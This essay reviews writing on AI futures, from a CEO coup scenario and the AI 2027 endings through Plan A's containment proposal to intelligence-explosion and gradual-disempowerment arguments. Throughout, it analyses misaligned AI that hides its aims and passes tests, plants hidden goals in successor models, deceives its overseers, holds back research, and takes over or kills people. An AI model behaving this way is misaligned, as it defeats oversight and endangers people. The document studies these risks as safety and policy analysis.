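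It may be tempting to say that tests work on honest AI and fail only on AI that is trying to hide something. This doesn't help, because the tester doesn't know which kind of AI is in front of him. Suppose the chief executive thinks there is a 70% chance that Agent-4 is loyal to him and a 30% chance that it has aims of its own and is hiding them. If it would pass every test in either case, then

P(loyal, given that it passes) = (0.7 × 1) ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

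and he has learned nothing from the tests. His order may even have made things worse. As a reader of the scenario noted, a secretly loyal AI has to be able to slip a hidden goal into its successor, and slipping in loyalty to the chief executive doesn't seem notably harder than slipping in any other goal.

Kastner himself suggests the easiest reconciliation, which is that (B) could hold because nobody runs the tests, even though good tests exist. Researchers would then know from past checks that their methods work, and the plot would succeed because the company had become careless or secretive. This version is the most believable, but it would also be the easiest to prevent.

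Kastner thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a plot, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. He recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies, tamper-proof oversight of all their employees, and security systems that no single person fully understands. Most of these measures involve watching people rather than reading machines' goals, so they could still work if (B) turned out to be true for technical reasons.

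A reader asked whether someone might "solve" alignment by aligning AI to a single person, since that might be simpler than aligning it to an abstraction like liberal democracy. The AI Futures Project replied that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence to one person, and that doing so probably involves solving the hard part of the technical problem. If so, a would-be dictator would still have to solve that part.

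Kastner also remarks that a chief executive using aligned AI to seize power and an AI exploiting him before turning on him "look basically identical from the outside". Like Filan in his conversation with Davidson, he hopes this will deter people. As with Reeves, the difference would appear only when the AI no longer needed the executive.

In a note to the scenario, Kastner adds that this kind of takeover would be less likely if alignment were hard. If solving it required a government-coordinated slowdown, officials would probably be watching what went on inside the company, which would restrict the chief executive too. The plot is therefore most likely to succeed if (A) comes true because alignment is easy enough for a company to achieve quickly and without outside scrutiny.

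### What the 2% to 20% covers

The AI Futures Project says that its estimate of a 2% to 20% chance of a dictatorial chief executive, conditional on humanity avoiding AI takeover, would be higher if it included small groups. With an illustrative 30% chance of AI takeover, the overall chance of avoiding it and getting such a dictator lies between

0.7 × 2% = 1.4%

and

0.7 × 20% = 14%.

The 2% to 20% estimate covers every way in which a chief executive might use AI to become dictator, not only Kastner's plot. It is conditional on humanity avoiding an AI takeover, rather than on (A). Humanity could also avoid a takeover without solving alignment, and AI might then be much less useful to a chief executive. Suppose that researchers solve alignment in half of the worlds without an AI takeover, and that chief executives become dictators only in that half. The chance in the worlds where alignment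 is solved would then be 4% to 40%. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the example shows how much the condition can matter.

Kastner's note about hard alignment complicates the multiplication further. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may also think that humanity will avoid AI takeover only if governments slow AI down and supervise the companies closely. That person should assign a lower probability to a chief executive becoming dictator than someone who expects alignment to be easy, so the two shouldn't multiply by the same 2% to 20%.

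### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kastner assumes that alignment is solved, whereas in *AI 2027* the characters may or may not solve it. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Its training had rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, but this had not made it honest. The Oversight Committee has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

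In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the company, the government and the military. The American and Chinese AI systems then agree on a joint successor, which both governments believe will work for everyone. Diseases and poverty largely disappear, and "to most humans, it looks like alignment was solved". In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in its way. Kastner's plot is largely the same, with the chief executive in Agent-4's place, and few people in either story could tell the two scenarios apart before 2030.

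In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and returns to AI that reasons in English, which people can read. The first such model, Safer-1, speeds up AI research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned. But the researchers can see in its reasoning how its goals differ from the ones they intended. They try different training methods until they get Safer-2, which is aligned.

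Here (A) comes true because (B) is false. This also makes a coup harder because, as the AI Futures Project points out, anyone who can detect misaligned thoughts can also detect hidden loyalties. Some members of the committee fantasise about taking over the world, but the chief executive in Kastner's scenario would have found it much harder to take power at this version of OpenBrain.

The models' reasoning doesn't stay readable. People can't fully follow Safer-3 and depend on Safer-2 to understand it. By April 2028, Safer-4 is far smarter than the best humans in every field, and the researchers disagree about whether it is really aligned. If it isn't, they will find out too late. The writers assume that it is aligned. They say this ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and that they don't recommend it as a plan. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most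 plausible to them.

In the slowdown ending, aligned AI doesn't settle who will rule. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls Safer-4, and members can read one another's exchanges with it. They keep the 2028 election mostly fair, but the ending leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power or keeps it indefinitely. China's most advanced AI is misaligned and secretly bargains with Safer-4 for a share of the resources in space, so a misaligned system can end up with a good deal of power even when the leading company solves alignment.

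### What Plan A assumes

A reader of Kastner's scenario asked why it treated cooperation with China as impossible. The AI Futures Project answered that it was working on a large project that would recommend cooperation. That project became *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which appeared in July 2026. It describes what the team thinks should happen, not what the team expects. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

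In an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, said that the plan replaces a race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team argues that slowing down would reduce the risk of losing control of AI and the concentration of power in companies and countries.

Plan A doesn't assume that alignment is solved. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains this most clearly, though Alexander, a blogger who helped with the writing, stresses that he speaks only for himself. Under the plan, the two countries move nearly all of their AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI become gradually more capable and stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the greatest human experts. These systems may be misaligned, so the plan relies on containing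 them in secure buildings and watching everything they do. People then use them for about ten years of research, including on alignment.

During those years, humanity avoids AI takeover without having (A). The 2% to 20% estimate includes this kind of world, but Kastner's scenario leaves it out. AI systems from other companies and countries also monitor the contained systems, so a chief executive couldn't easily have a private AI that answers only to him.

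The last stage of the plan depends much more on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy. If a leader attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AI would refuse. This is safe only if (A) is true and (B) is false, because people must know what goals the systems have before giving them this control. Obedience wouldn't be enough, since the AI must refuse some orders from a head of government.

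In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers agreed that making AI good enough at philosophy for such a handover may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The writer wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully. In another discussion, a reader suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. On that view, a decade of research would be nowhere near enough, even with millions of brilliant AI researchers.

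Alexander says that superintelligence could wait until 2100 if necessary, but only after the handover has made waiting much safer. Before then, the agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. The team also estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips and might use them to reach a dangerous lead after a little more than a decade. Under the plan, researchers therefore have perhaps ten or twenty years to align AI at the level of the greatest human experts and find a way to check that they have succeeded.

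## Grand challenges after an intelligence explosion

Plan A would delay superintelligence so that people have time to prepare for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, March 2025) describes what they would need to prepare for. It argues that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Decisions about new weapons, political power, digital minds and outer space would then arise faster than governments usually make decisions.

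MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that solving alignment would not take care of everything else. They wrote the paper to oppose an "all or nothing" view of AI, on which either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use aligned AI to solve all their other problems. They don't dispute that failure could be that bad.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the speed with a thought experiment in which the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 all arrive within ten years of 1925. On that timeline, the United States drops the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that the administration would probably have chosen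 a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

Events would come ten times faster, while human brains and official timetables would keep roughly their old pace. If people thought and acted ten times faster too, the same events would just happen sooner. The paper compares the mismatch to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### A century in a decade

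The paper estimates that AI models become about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, while the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let AI's research effort grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for the number of human researchers. Once AI does as much research as people do, which the paper considers likely within two decades, total research effort would start growing at closer to AI's rate.

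Extra researchers don't produce a proportional amount of extra progress, however. They duplicate one another's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. The authors use a standard formula from the economics of growth that allows for both:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The values of λ (0.75) and β (2.4) follow the economists Bloom and colleagues. With these values, 100 times as many researchers produce only about 30 times as much progress at first, and each doubling of the level of technology makes further progress about five times harder.

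If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology settles into growing at

0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

To make progress ten times faster straight away, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase is

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620.

If the effort builds up gradually instead, it has to double about once a year, which comes to roughly a thousandfold over the decade.

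The authors' conservative scenario goes far beyond this. Developers can no longer make training runs bigger, AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and the other trends slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. The formula then gives more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. (The paper elsewhere gives this scenario a ten-billion-fold increase, but fivefold growth for ten years comes to ten million.)

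The main objection is that research involves more than thinking. Chemists need laboratories, and a drug trial takes time however clever its designers are. The paper assumes that laboratories and other physical inputs account for 30% of research effort, based on how research budgets divide between labour and other costs. If those inputs didn't grow at all, the required increase in thinking would be roughly ten times larger, or about 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

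Experiments that have to happen one after another are harder to get around. In a footnote, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a formula in which extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do but wait, a point it credits to the economist Philip Trammell. Multiplying research effort by ten million then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". The shortfall may be greater than this suggests, because progress is 13 times faster only once the whole increase has arrived. If research effort grew steadily over the decade, progress would average about seven times the old rate, giving 70 years of progress.

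MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could get far more out of each experiment, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that very fast progress in subjects such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere. That would raise the average rate of progress, but it also matters which subjects advance. Asteroid mining, for example, would require not just mathematics but what they call an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots, and output doubles every few years or even months.

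The growth calculation assumes only that AI does good research, not that it is obedient. A misaligned system trying to keep its developers' trust might also do good research, as it could for Nathan Reeves. Progress would be slower if such a system held back its best work.

### What counts as a grand challenge

A development is a grand challenge if how it is handled changes the expected value of the future of life from Earth by at least 0.1%. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The 0.1% is a share of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together to produce the best outcome.

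One of their examples is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. Suppose those resources would otherwise have produced 1% of the best possible value, and would produce nothing under the regime. If good policy lowered the chance of the seizure by ten percentage points, it would change the expected value of the future by

10% × 1% = 0.1%,

which is just enough to count.

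The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The concept of a grand challenge also includes smaller losses, such as losing 1% of resources. It includes losses of expected value even when humanity's potential survives. For example, if a totalitarian regime ruled the whole world and a revolution could succeed but almost certainly wouldn't, humanity would keep its potential but lose most of the value it could expect. The concept can also be applied to the next few decades alone, so people who don't care about the distant future can still use it.

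Because the threshold is so low, the challenges that meet it can differ greatly in size and could deserve very different amounts of effort. For example, if good handling lowered the chance of AI takeover by ten percentage points, and a takeover would destroy nearly all the value of a nearly ideal future, the difference would be about 10% of that value, or a hundred times the threshold.

### AI takeover and the rest of the list

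The paper lists AI takeover as the first challenge. It says there are reasonable arguments for expecting takeover by default, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. It also says that there is no widely accepted method for aligning advanced AI, and that leading experts consider the risk substantial. In a survey it cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, just over half gave at least a 10% chance of loss of control causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The paper says the risk gets much less attention than it should.

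MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss alignment for a few paragraphs, then leave it to other writers. This limits the paper's scope but doesn't imply that anyone has solved alignment or will. Moorhouse later told a reader that he thought humanity would more likely than not avoid a full AI takeover, and that this made the problems that would come afterward worth studying. He added that he and MacAskill weren't claiming with full confidence that anyone could align superintelligence.

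The table gives most of the other challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse supply the examples, and the last column applies the obedience assumption to them.

| Challenge | Example | What stays open if AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Highly destructive technologies | A deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, all stored in one large hangar | Some operators want to do harm |
| Value lock-in | A regime whose AI officials never change their minds | Whose values last, and whether anyone can revise them |
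| Space governance | One country claims the asteroids, and later other stars, before anyone else can | Who may own what |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that neglect safety outgrow the careful ones | How rivals can stop a race that none of them dares to leave |
| Epistemic disruption | AI argues brilliantly for false claims | Some operators want to mislead people |
| Abundance | Growth makes everyone rich, or only a few | How to share the gains |
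| Unknown unknowns | A discovery overturns accepted ideas about ethics | Whether people will listen |

The competitive pressures also include gradual disempowerment, in which people hand task after task to AI until they have little influence left. The remaining two challenges, concentrated power and digital minds, are the clearest examples of how much obedient AI can solve.

### Wealth and power without a coup

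MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the loyal armies and bureaucracies that Davidson and his co-authors studied, and also describe ways power could concentrate without a coup. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and people who owned neither would find it much harder to improve their position through work.

Small leads could also become large ones. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is a year ahead. While both grow at 5% a year, the leader is 5% richer. Once output doubles every year, the same one-year lead makes the leader twice as rich.

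A company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent. It might buy the best sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or build solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear. The paper compares this to Russia, which used better military technology, among other advantages, to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still benefits from that land. Space offers far more resources, since the Earth receives only about two billionths of the Sun's output. The first country to build industry there could come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer.

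If every AI system obeyed its operator, no system would seize wealth for itself, and governments could use AI to find monopolies or design fairer taxes. But the largest landowner would have obedient AI too, and could afford more of it. Because obedient AI helps people get what they want in proportion to how much of it they control, it would probably widen existing inequalities.

AI with good values might refuse to help with an extreme attempt to gain power, but it would first have to recognise the attempt. Each patent application or land purchase could be legal and look like ordinary business. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest designing AI to refuse to help with such attempts even when they are legal, which goes beyond the refusal to break the law that *AI-Enabled Coups* mainly relies on. They also suggest spreading data centres and the most important parts of chip production across several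 democratic countries, so that no single company or government controls most of the AI.

### Digital minds

Some future AI systems might be conscious or matter morally for some other reason. People would then have to consider what happens to these systems as well as what the systems do. Nobody knows what makes something conscious, so companies may create vast numbers of AI systems without anyone knowing whether they can suffer.

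Settling that would still leave ethical questions open. One is whether a digital being that splits into several copies, which then lead different lives, has died when someone deletes one of them. Another is what preferences a company may give to a being it creates. Political rights are especially difficult because, if each copy had a vote, the copies of a single system that kept doubling would outnumber the world's eight billion people after 33 doublings.

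The paper predicts that commercial pressure will make these questions harder to answer. Customers will want companions and assistants that seem to have feelings, so companies may build systems that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. Companies also have reason to train AI to say that it enjoys serving people, or that it isn't conscious, whatever the truth. The paper compares the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which farmers have bred to grow as fast as possible and which have no say in the matter.

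Obedient AI could help with some of this by researching consciousness, comparing proposed laws, and looking for ways to do useful work without creating anything that suffers. But its testimony about its welfare would be nearly worthless if its developers had trained it to say what they wanted. A system that never objects to its treatment might be content, or it might have learned not to object.

Most of the challenges can be studied with obedience taken as given, but if digital minds are conscious, making them obey may be part of how they are wronged. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring that conscious digital minds be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say when they want to leave their situation. A mind that met these requirements wouldn't always do what its operator wanted. So if AI systems turned out to be conscious, people might have to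 give up some of the obedience that made the systems safe to use.

The paper links this challenge to AI takeover. Letting AI systems own property and make contracts might give them less reason to deceive people or seize power, because they could pursue their aims openly. But the same rights would also give a misaligned system more power to begin with, and concern for AI welfare might rule out some methods of alignment and control. Anyone who assumed that AI was already obedient would overlook the first benefit, since an obedient AI would not rebel even without these rights.

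### Why not leave the rest to superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves raise an objection to preparing for the other challenges. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and those challenges won't matter. If it is aligned, it can solve them better than anyone could today. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave the rest for later.

They accept this for some problems. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, there is little point in hiring more people to search for them by hand. They also think nanotechnology and ways of reshaping human preferences will probably come late enough for most preparation to wait. But other challenges may arrive before superintelligence can help.

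Engineered diseases are a good example. Suppose AI lets a small group design a very dangerous virus, and superintelligence arrives two years later. Obedience makes this danger worse because the AI does what the group asks. Aligned superintelligence might then design an excellent vaccine, but it couldn't undo two years of deaths. Lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for spotting new diseases could help in the meantime if they were already in place. Preparing them could be worthwhile even if the later superintelligence weren't aligned, although if it took over, they might have given people only those two years.

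This example depends on how long AI takes to go from designing viruses to superintelligence. If it took a few weeks, early preparation would protect people for only those weeks. A very fast intelligence explosion therefore weakens the argument based on challenges that arrive early, but it strengthens the authors' other argument, that some solutions are available only beforehand.

They imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will share its benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of winning, and that the winner would keep 80% of the resources and give the loser 20%. Suppose also that each country values a share of resources by its square root, which means that the first resources matter more to it than later ones. Before the race ends, each country compares

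with the agreement: 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

with

without the agreement: 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5.

Both countries want the agreement. But once one of them has won, it gets √0.8 ≈ 0.89 by sharing and 1 by keeping everything, so it no longer has a selfish reason to sign. A 50% chance that AI takes over and leaves both countries with nothing would halve both earlier numbers, so each country would still want the agreement but would gain only half as much from it.

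The difficulty is making the winner keep its word. The paper acknowledges that this would be very hard and suggests that AI could help. But an AI that enforced the agreement would have to follow it even when the winner's leaders ordered otherwise, and the other country would need some way to check this in advance. The countries can only make the agreement before superintelligence arrives, but it may still depend on someone later solving alignment in a sense that goes beyond making AI obey its owner.

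Other opportunities close for less dramatic reasons. Treaties take years to negotiate and can then last for decades. The main agreement on outer space has hardly changed in almost 60 years, and the 2025 paper predicted major new space agreements by about 2027. Leaders also serve for years at a time, so those in office when an intelligence explosion starts may still be there when it ends. The habits that developers give AI advisers now, such as flattering or challenging politicians, may also carry over to far more capable ones.

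### Readers who would put alignment first

The forum reader who objected that the other challenges arise only if humans control superintelligence put the chance of AI takeover at about 90%. The reader thought the only workable way to avoid a takeover was to stop building superintelligence, which would also remove nearly all the other challenges, and therefore argued that a global moratorium should come first.

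Moorhouse replied that a danger that could ruin everything doesn't necessarily deserve all the effort. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the other preparations, but couples don't spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. The reader answered that car crashes are rare, and that a better comparison would be a wedding where one partner is about to leave for Mars on a mission that half the engineers on the guest list expect to be fatal.

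Moorhouse also used numbers to argue that the disagreement might be less sharp than it seemed. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another at 1%, and they agree about everything else. The first should consider work on takeover 60 times as important as the second does, but should still consider other work about 0.4 times as important (40 ÷ 99). This is a fair defence of doing some of the other work. But anyone dividing a budget has to compare the two kinds, and the first person should favour work on takeover over the rest about 150 times more strongly than the second does (60 ÷ 0.4).

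The objection is strongest against one of the paper's suggestions for slowing an intelligence explosion, which is to start it earlier. If researchers find better algorithms now, AI will have fewer left to discover all at once, and the fastest period might be easier to manage. The reader called this reckless because nobody knows how close AI is to improving itself rapidly. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally brought such an explosion forward or made it more likely. He also accepted that the paper should perhaps have emphasised the option of a pause. Starting earlier might give governments a smoother transition but take away time that alignment researchers need, so the authors can't judge it properly while leaving takeover to other writers.

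### Better futures, if humanity survives

MacAskill went further in a series of essays that Forethought released in August 2025. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes "Surviving", which means avoiding catastrophes that leave the future with almost no value, from "Flourishing", which means making the future better if humanity does survive. Misaligned AI takeover belongs to the first category, along with extinction. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, turn this into a simple model:

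expected value of the future = S × F

S is the probability of surviving this century, and F is how good the future will be in that case, as a fraction of the best that people could achieve.

MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as it could be, which he says is close to his own view. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best possible value. Guaranteeing the best future for those who survive would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

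This conclusion depends at least as much on the 10% as on optimism about alignment. If the chance of survival were only 50%, the gains from survival and flourishing would be 5% and 45%, so flourishing would still offer nine times as much. The gains become equal only when the chance of survival falls to 10%. So even someone who thought AI takeover was 90% likely could accept that the two problems were equally large, if they also accepted that a surviving civilisation would probably achieve only a tenth of what it could.

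The model doesn't show that anyone can make the future flourish, and MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that work on flourishing has roughly the same priority as work on survival. Someone who knew a promising way to prevent takeover but no reliable way to improve a future that might last millions of years would have good reason to work on preventing takeover.

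The fourth essay in the series, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), addresses part of this worry by describing how decisions made this century might last. In one example, a dominant government wants to preserve a constitution forever. It aligns an AI with the constitution, gives the AI the power to enforce it, and stores copies of the AI in several places. As later systems learn and change, the government reloads the original AI to check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

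This plan requires something close to Carlsmith's permanent safety, because a small error in the AI's goals could last as long as the constitution. Other mechanisms in the essay depend less on alignment. For example, a ruler who never aged could keep his values without aligned AI, though he would still have to stay in power.

MacAskill also qualifies the idea that AI takeover leaves the future with almost no value. If AI disempowered or killed humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation. That would be a long-term disaster only if the AI's civilisation were worse than a human one. He suspects that most readers will think it would be, but points out that this is a judgement about the quality of a civilisation, much like comparing a world led by the United States with one led by China.

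In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum critic accepts that some decisions might last that long, but finds no evidence in the essay that their effect on the future's expected value is predictable. For example, the constitution's drafters might be able to preserve it for a million years without knowing whether this would make those years better.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) covers practical steps and assumes survival. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined the proposals deeply. He explains in the first essay that his broader aim is a society that could move towards the best outcomes without having to know in advance what they are. He therefore wants AI that not only accepts human correction but also has good values and reflects on them. The programme sets aside worlds where AI has taken over, but the AI he wants in the remaining worlds is closer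 to value alignment than to obedience.

In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited forum readers to spend a week in April discussing the essays in the series and asking Moorhouse questions. In his work on AI character, MacAskill pursues the same hope for AI with good values.

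## Losing influence while every AI does as it is told

A coup needs a plotter, and an engineered disease needs somebody who wants to release it. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) begins without assuming either. Herd thought researchers could probably build AI that does what a particular person wants, but he wasn't sure he should keep helping them until he understood what would happen next.

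### Many owners and one attacker

Herd expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) to take orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. He also thinks obedience is easier to build than value alignment, partly because people can correct an obedient system's errors along the way. Even if that argument is weak, the people in charge can use it as an excuse to build the obedient AI they already wanted.

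The first owners could then try to stop everyone else from building AGI, which alignment researchers call a "pivotal act". If AI improves fairly slowly, no early system could do this cleanly. The owners would have to hack into and sabotage rival projects, then watch the world for new ones. They might not dare to try, and if they did, they might fail or start a nuclear war. If nobody carries out a pivotal act, more and more people will own AGI that can improve itself.

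In Herd's scenario, an owner eventually tells his AI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AI might build robot factories underground, or far from Earth, and wait until it has a weapon that nobody can stop. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win, so peaceful owners take a risk by waiting. He compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players.

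In a strict prisoner's dilemma, attacking pays whatever the others do. That isn't true of an owner who would rather share a peaceful world than rule a ruined one. He gains by attacking only if he expects someone else to attack, so inspections and treaties might reassure him. They wouldn't restrain an owner who simply wants to rule, and the more owners there are, the more likely it is that one of them does. Suppose each owner independently has a one in a thousand chance per year of ordering an attack. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then

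with 9 owners: 0.999^(9 × 10) ≈ 91%

with 1,000 owners: 0.999^(1,000 × 10) ≈ 0.005%.

Herd also makes the comparison to nuclear weapons, which nine countries have. Deterrence and agreements against proliferation have worked so far, but with only nine participants.

Several things could prevent this outcome. Value alignment might turn out to be as easy as obedience. A few owners with similar values might stop proliferation together, or a coalition might use its AI to watch everyone else, perhaps with encryption that preserves some privacy. The attack might also be infeasible. In a version of the argument that Herd credits to Eli Tyre, military technology must favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and it must be cheap or easy to develop quietly. If a decisive weapon required enormous, visible factories, the other owners would have time to respond.

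Two days after publishing the essay, Herd revised his conclusion. He now thought the danger would be so obvious that the first owners of obedient AI would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. He hopes they will declare a global moratorium, enforce it with as little force as they can, and share the benefits of AI widely. In his best case, they would then use their obedient AI to solve value alignment and hand control to a system with good values before somebody vicious got hold of an obedient one.

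### Needing people less

Herd's disaster still requires one person to order an attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control without anyone, human or AI, trying to seize it. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because these systems depend on people. Voters and shoppers influence them deliberately. Workers, taxpayers and officials also influence them just by being necessary, and this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without such people.

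In the economy, the pressure comes from ordinary competition. A reader of the paper described two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. Company A employs one person for $5,000 and runs five AI workers with the rest, while Company B spends it all on ten AI workers. Investors prefer B because it gets more workers for the same money, and A eventually goes bankrupt. A's owner would lose the company even if he were generous and his AI perfectly obedient.

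A state that taxes AI profits instead of its citizens' work has less reason to listen to those citizens. Replacing staff with AI also removes a restraint on the state, because bureaucracies today can only do what human staff can think of and are willing to carry out, a point that one of the authors stressed in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. AI also changes culture as it produces more of what people read and watch, and becomes a companion to some of them. If a state or company can use AI to shape what people believe, people will find it harder to organise against that state or company.

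People normally use one of these systems to repair another. For example, voters might demand a law to protect jobs. But the companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and winning over the public. If the law fails, they replace more workers and have more to spend next time. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up without enough resources even to feed themselves, and that this could lead to extinction.

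The paper doesn't assume that anyone has solved alignment. It claims that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", which would be true whether or not such methods exist. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the scenario doesn't require AI systems to be misaligned, disobey or misunderstand instructions, revolt, or collude against people. That amounts to granting the obedience assumption. But one author later said the paper was about a long period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation. Another was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it might make AI takeover more likely.

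Owners could also gradually lose obedient AI through their own choices. A defender of the paper imagined an AI telling its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The AI has been honest, and an owner who is afraid of losing may well say yes. If owners take this gamble seven times in a row, the chance that every successor is aligned is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

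Mowshowitz thinks the argument needs another premise, which the paper leaves unstated, that owners will increasingly let AI act on its own because supervising it takes time and rivals won't wait. He says the economist Tyler Cowen missed this when he assumed that people would control every AI system because they would own it. An AI whose owner tells it to make as much money as possible and then leaves it alone is still following instructions. The owner may even be able to stop it at any time, but then a competitor's AI will take its place. By Carlsmith's definition this isn't an AI takeover, because the owner gives up power voluntarily, even though the alternative is bankruptcy.

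Gradual loss of influence also depends on the speed of AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, points out that they combine human disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes implicitly. If progress stalled while companies still needed many workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power. If progress were very fast, a coup or an AI takeover might happen first. One *Gradual Disempowerment* author accepted that expecting faster change would be a good objection.

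### Governments that live off AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a narrower argument about money. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools because educated workers earn more, but once AI does the work, schools only cost it money. Drago and Laine expect companies first to stop hiring beginners, then to lay off people at higher and higher levels.

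States that live off oil or minerals offer a precedent for this loss of influence. Many of them have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." According to Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center, resource wealth lets a government avoid taxing its people, who then have less reason to hold it to account. She cites a finding that every 1% of GDP earned from resources is associated with a 0.2 percentage point fall in tax revenue as a share of GDP.

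Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies pushed the OECD figure towards those levels, that would suggest the intelligence curse was taking hold.

But the same revenue can lead to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, Oman reduced child mortality from 159 per thousand live births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has done better than both, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

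Drago and Laine address each of the oil states that turned out well. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and few countries can match that. Research they cite suggests that Oman's ruler built a welfare state because he feared revolt, and they expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear. That expectation is the least tested part of the analogy, because every oil state so far has needed human soldiers and officials. Norway's example suggests fairly clearly that democracies should secure everyone's share of AI income while governments still need voters' work. Drago and Laine worry that a country that did this might fall behind rivals that didn't.

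The argument is strongest when AI is obedient, because a government could not rely on an AI system with aims of its own for income, and could rely on it even less for policing. Intent alignment would therefore strengthen the incentive that Drago and Laine fear. It would also give a government that wanted to share the wealth a dependable way to produce it.

### Wouldn't the AI warn people?

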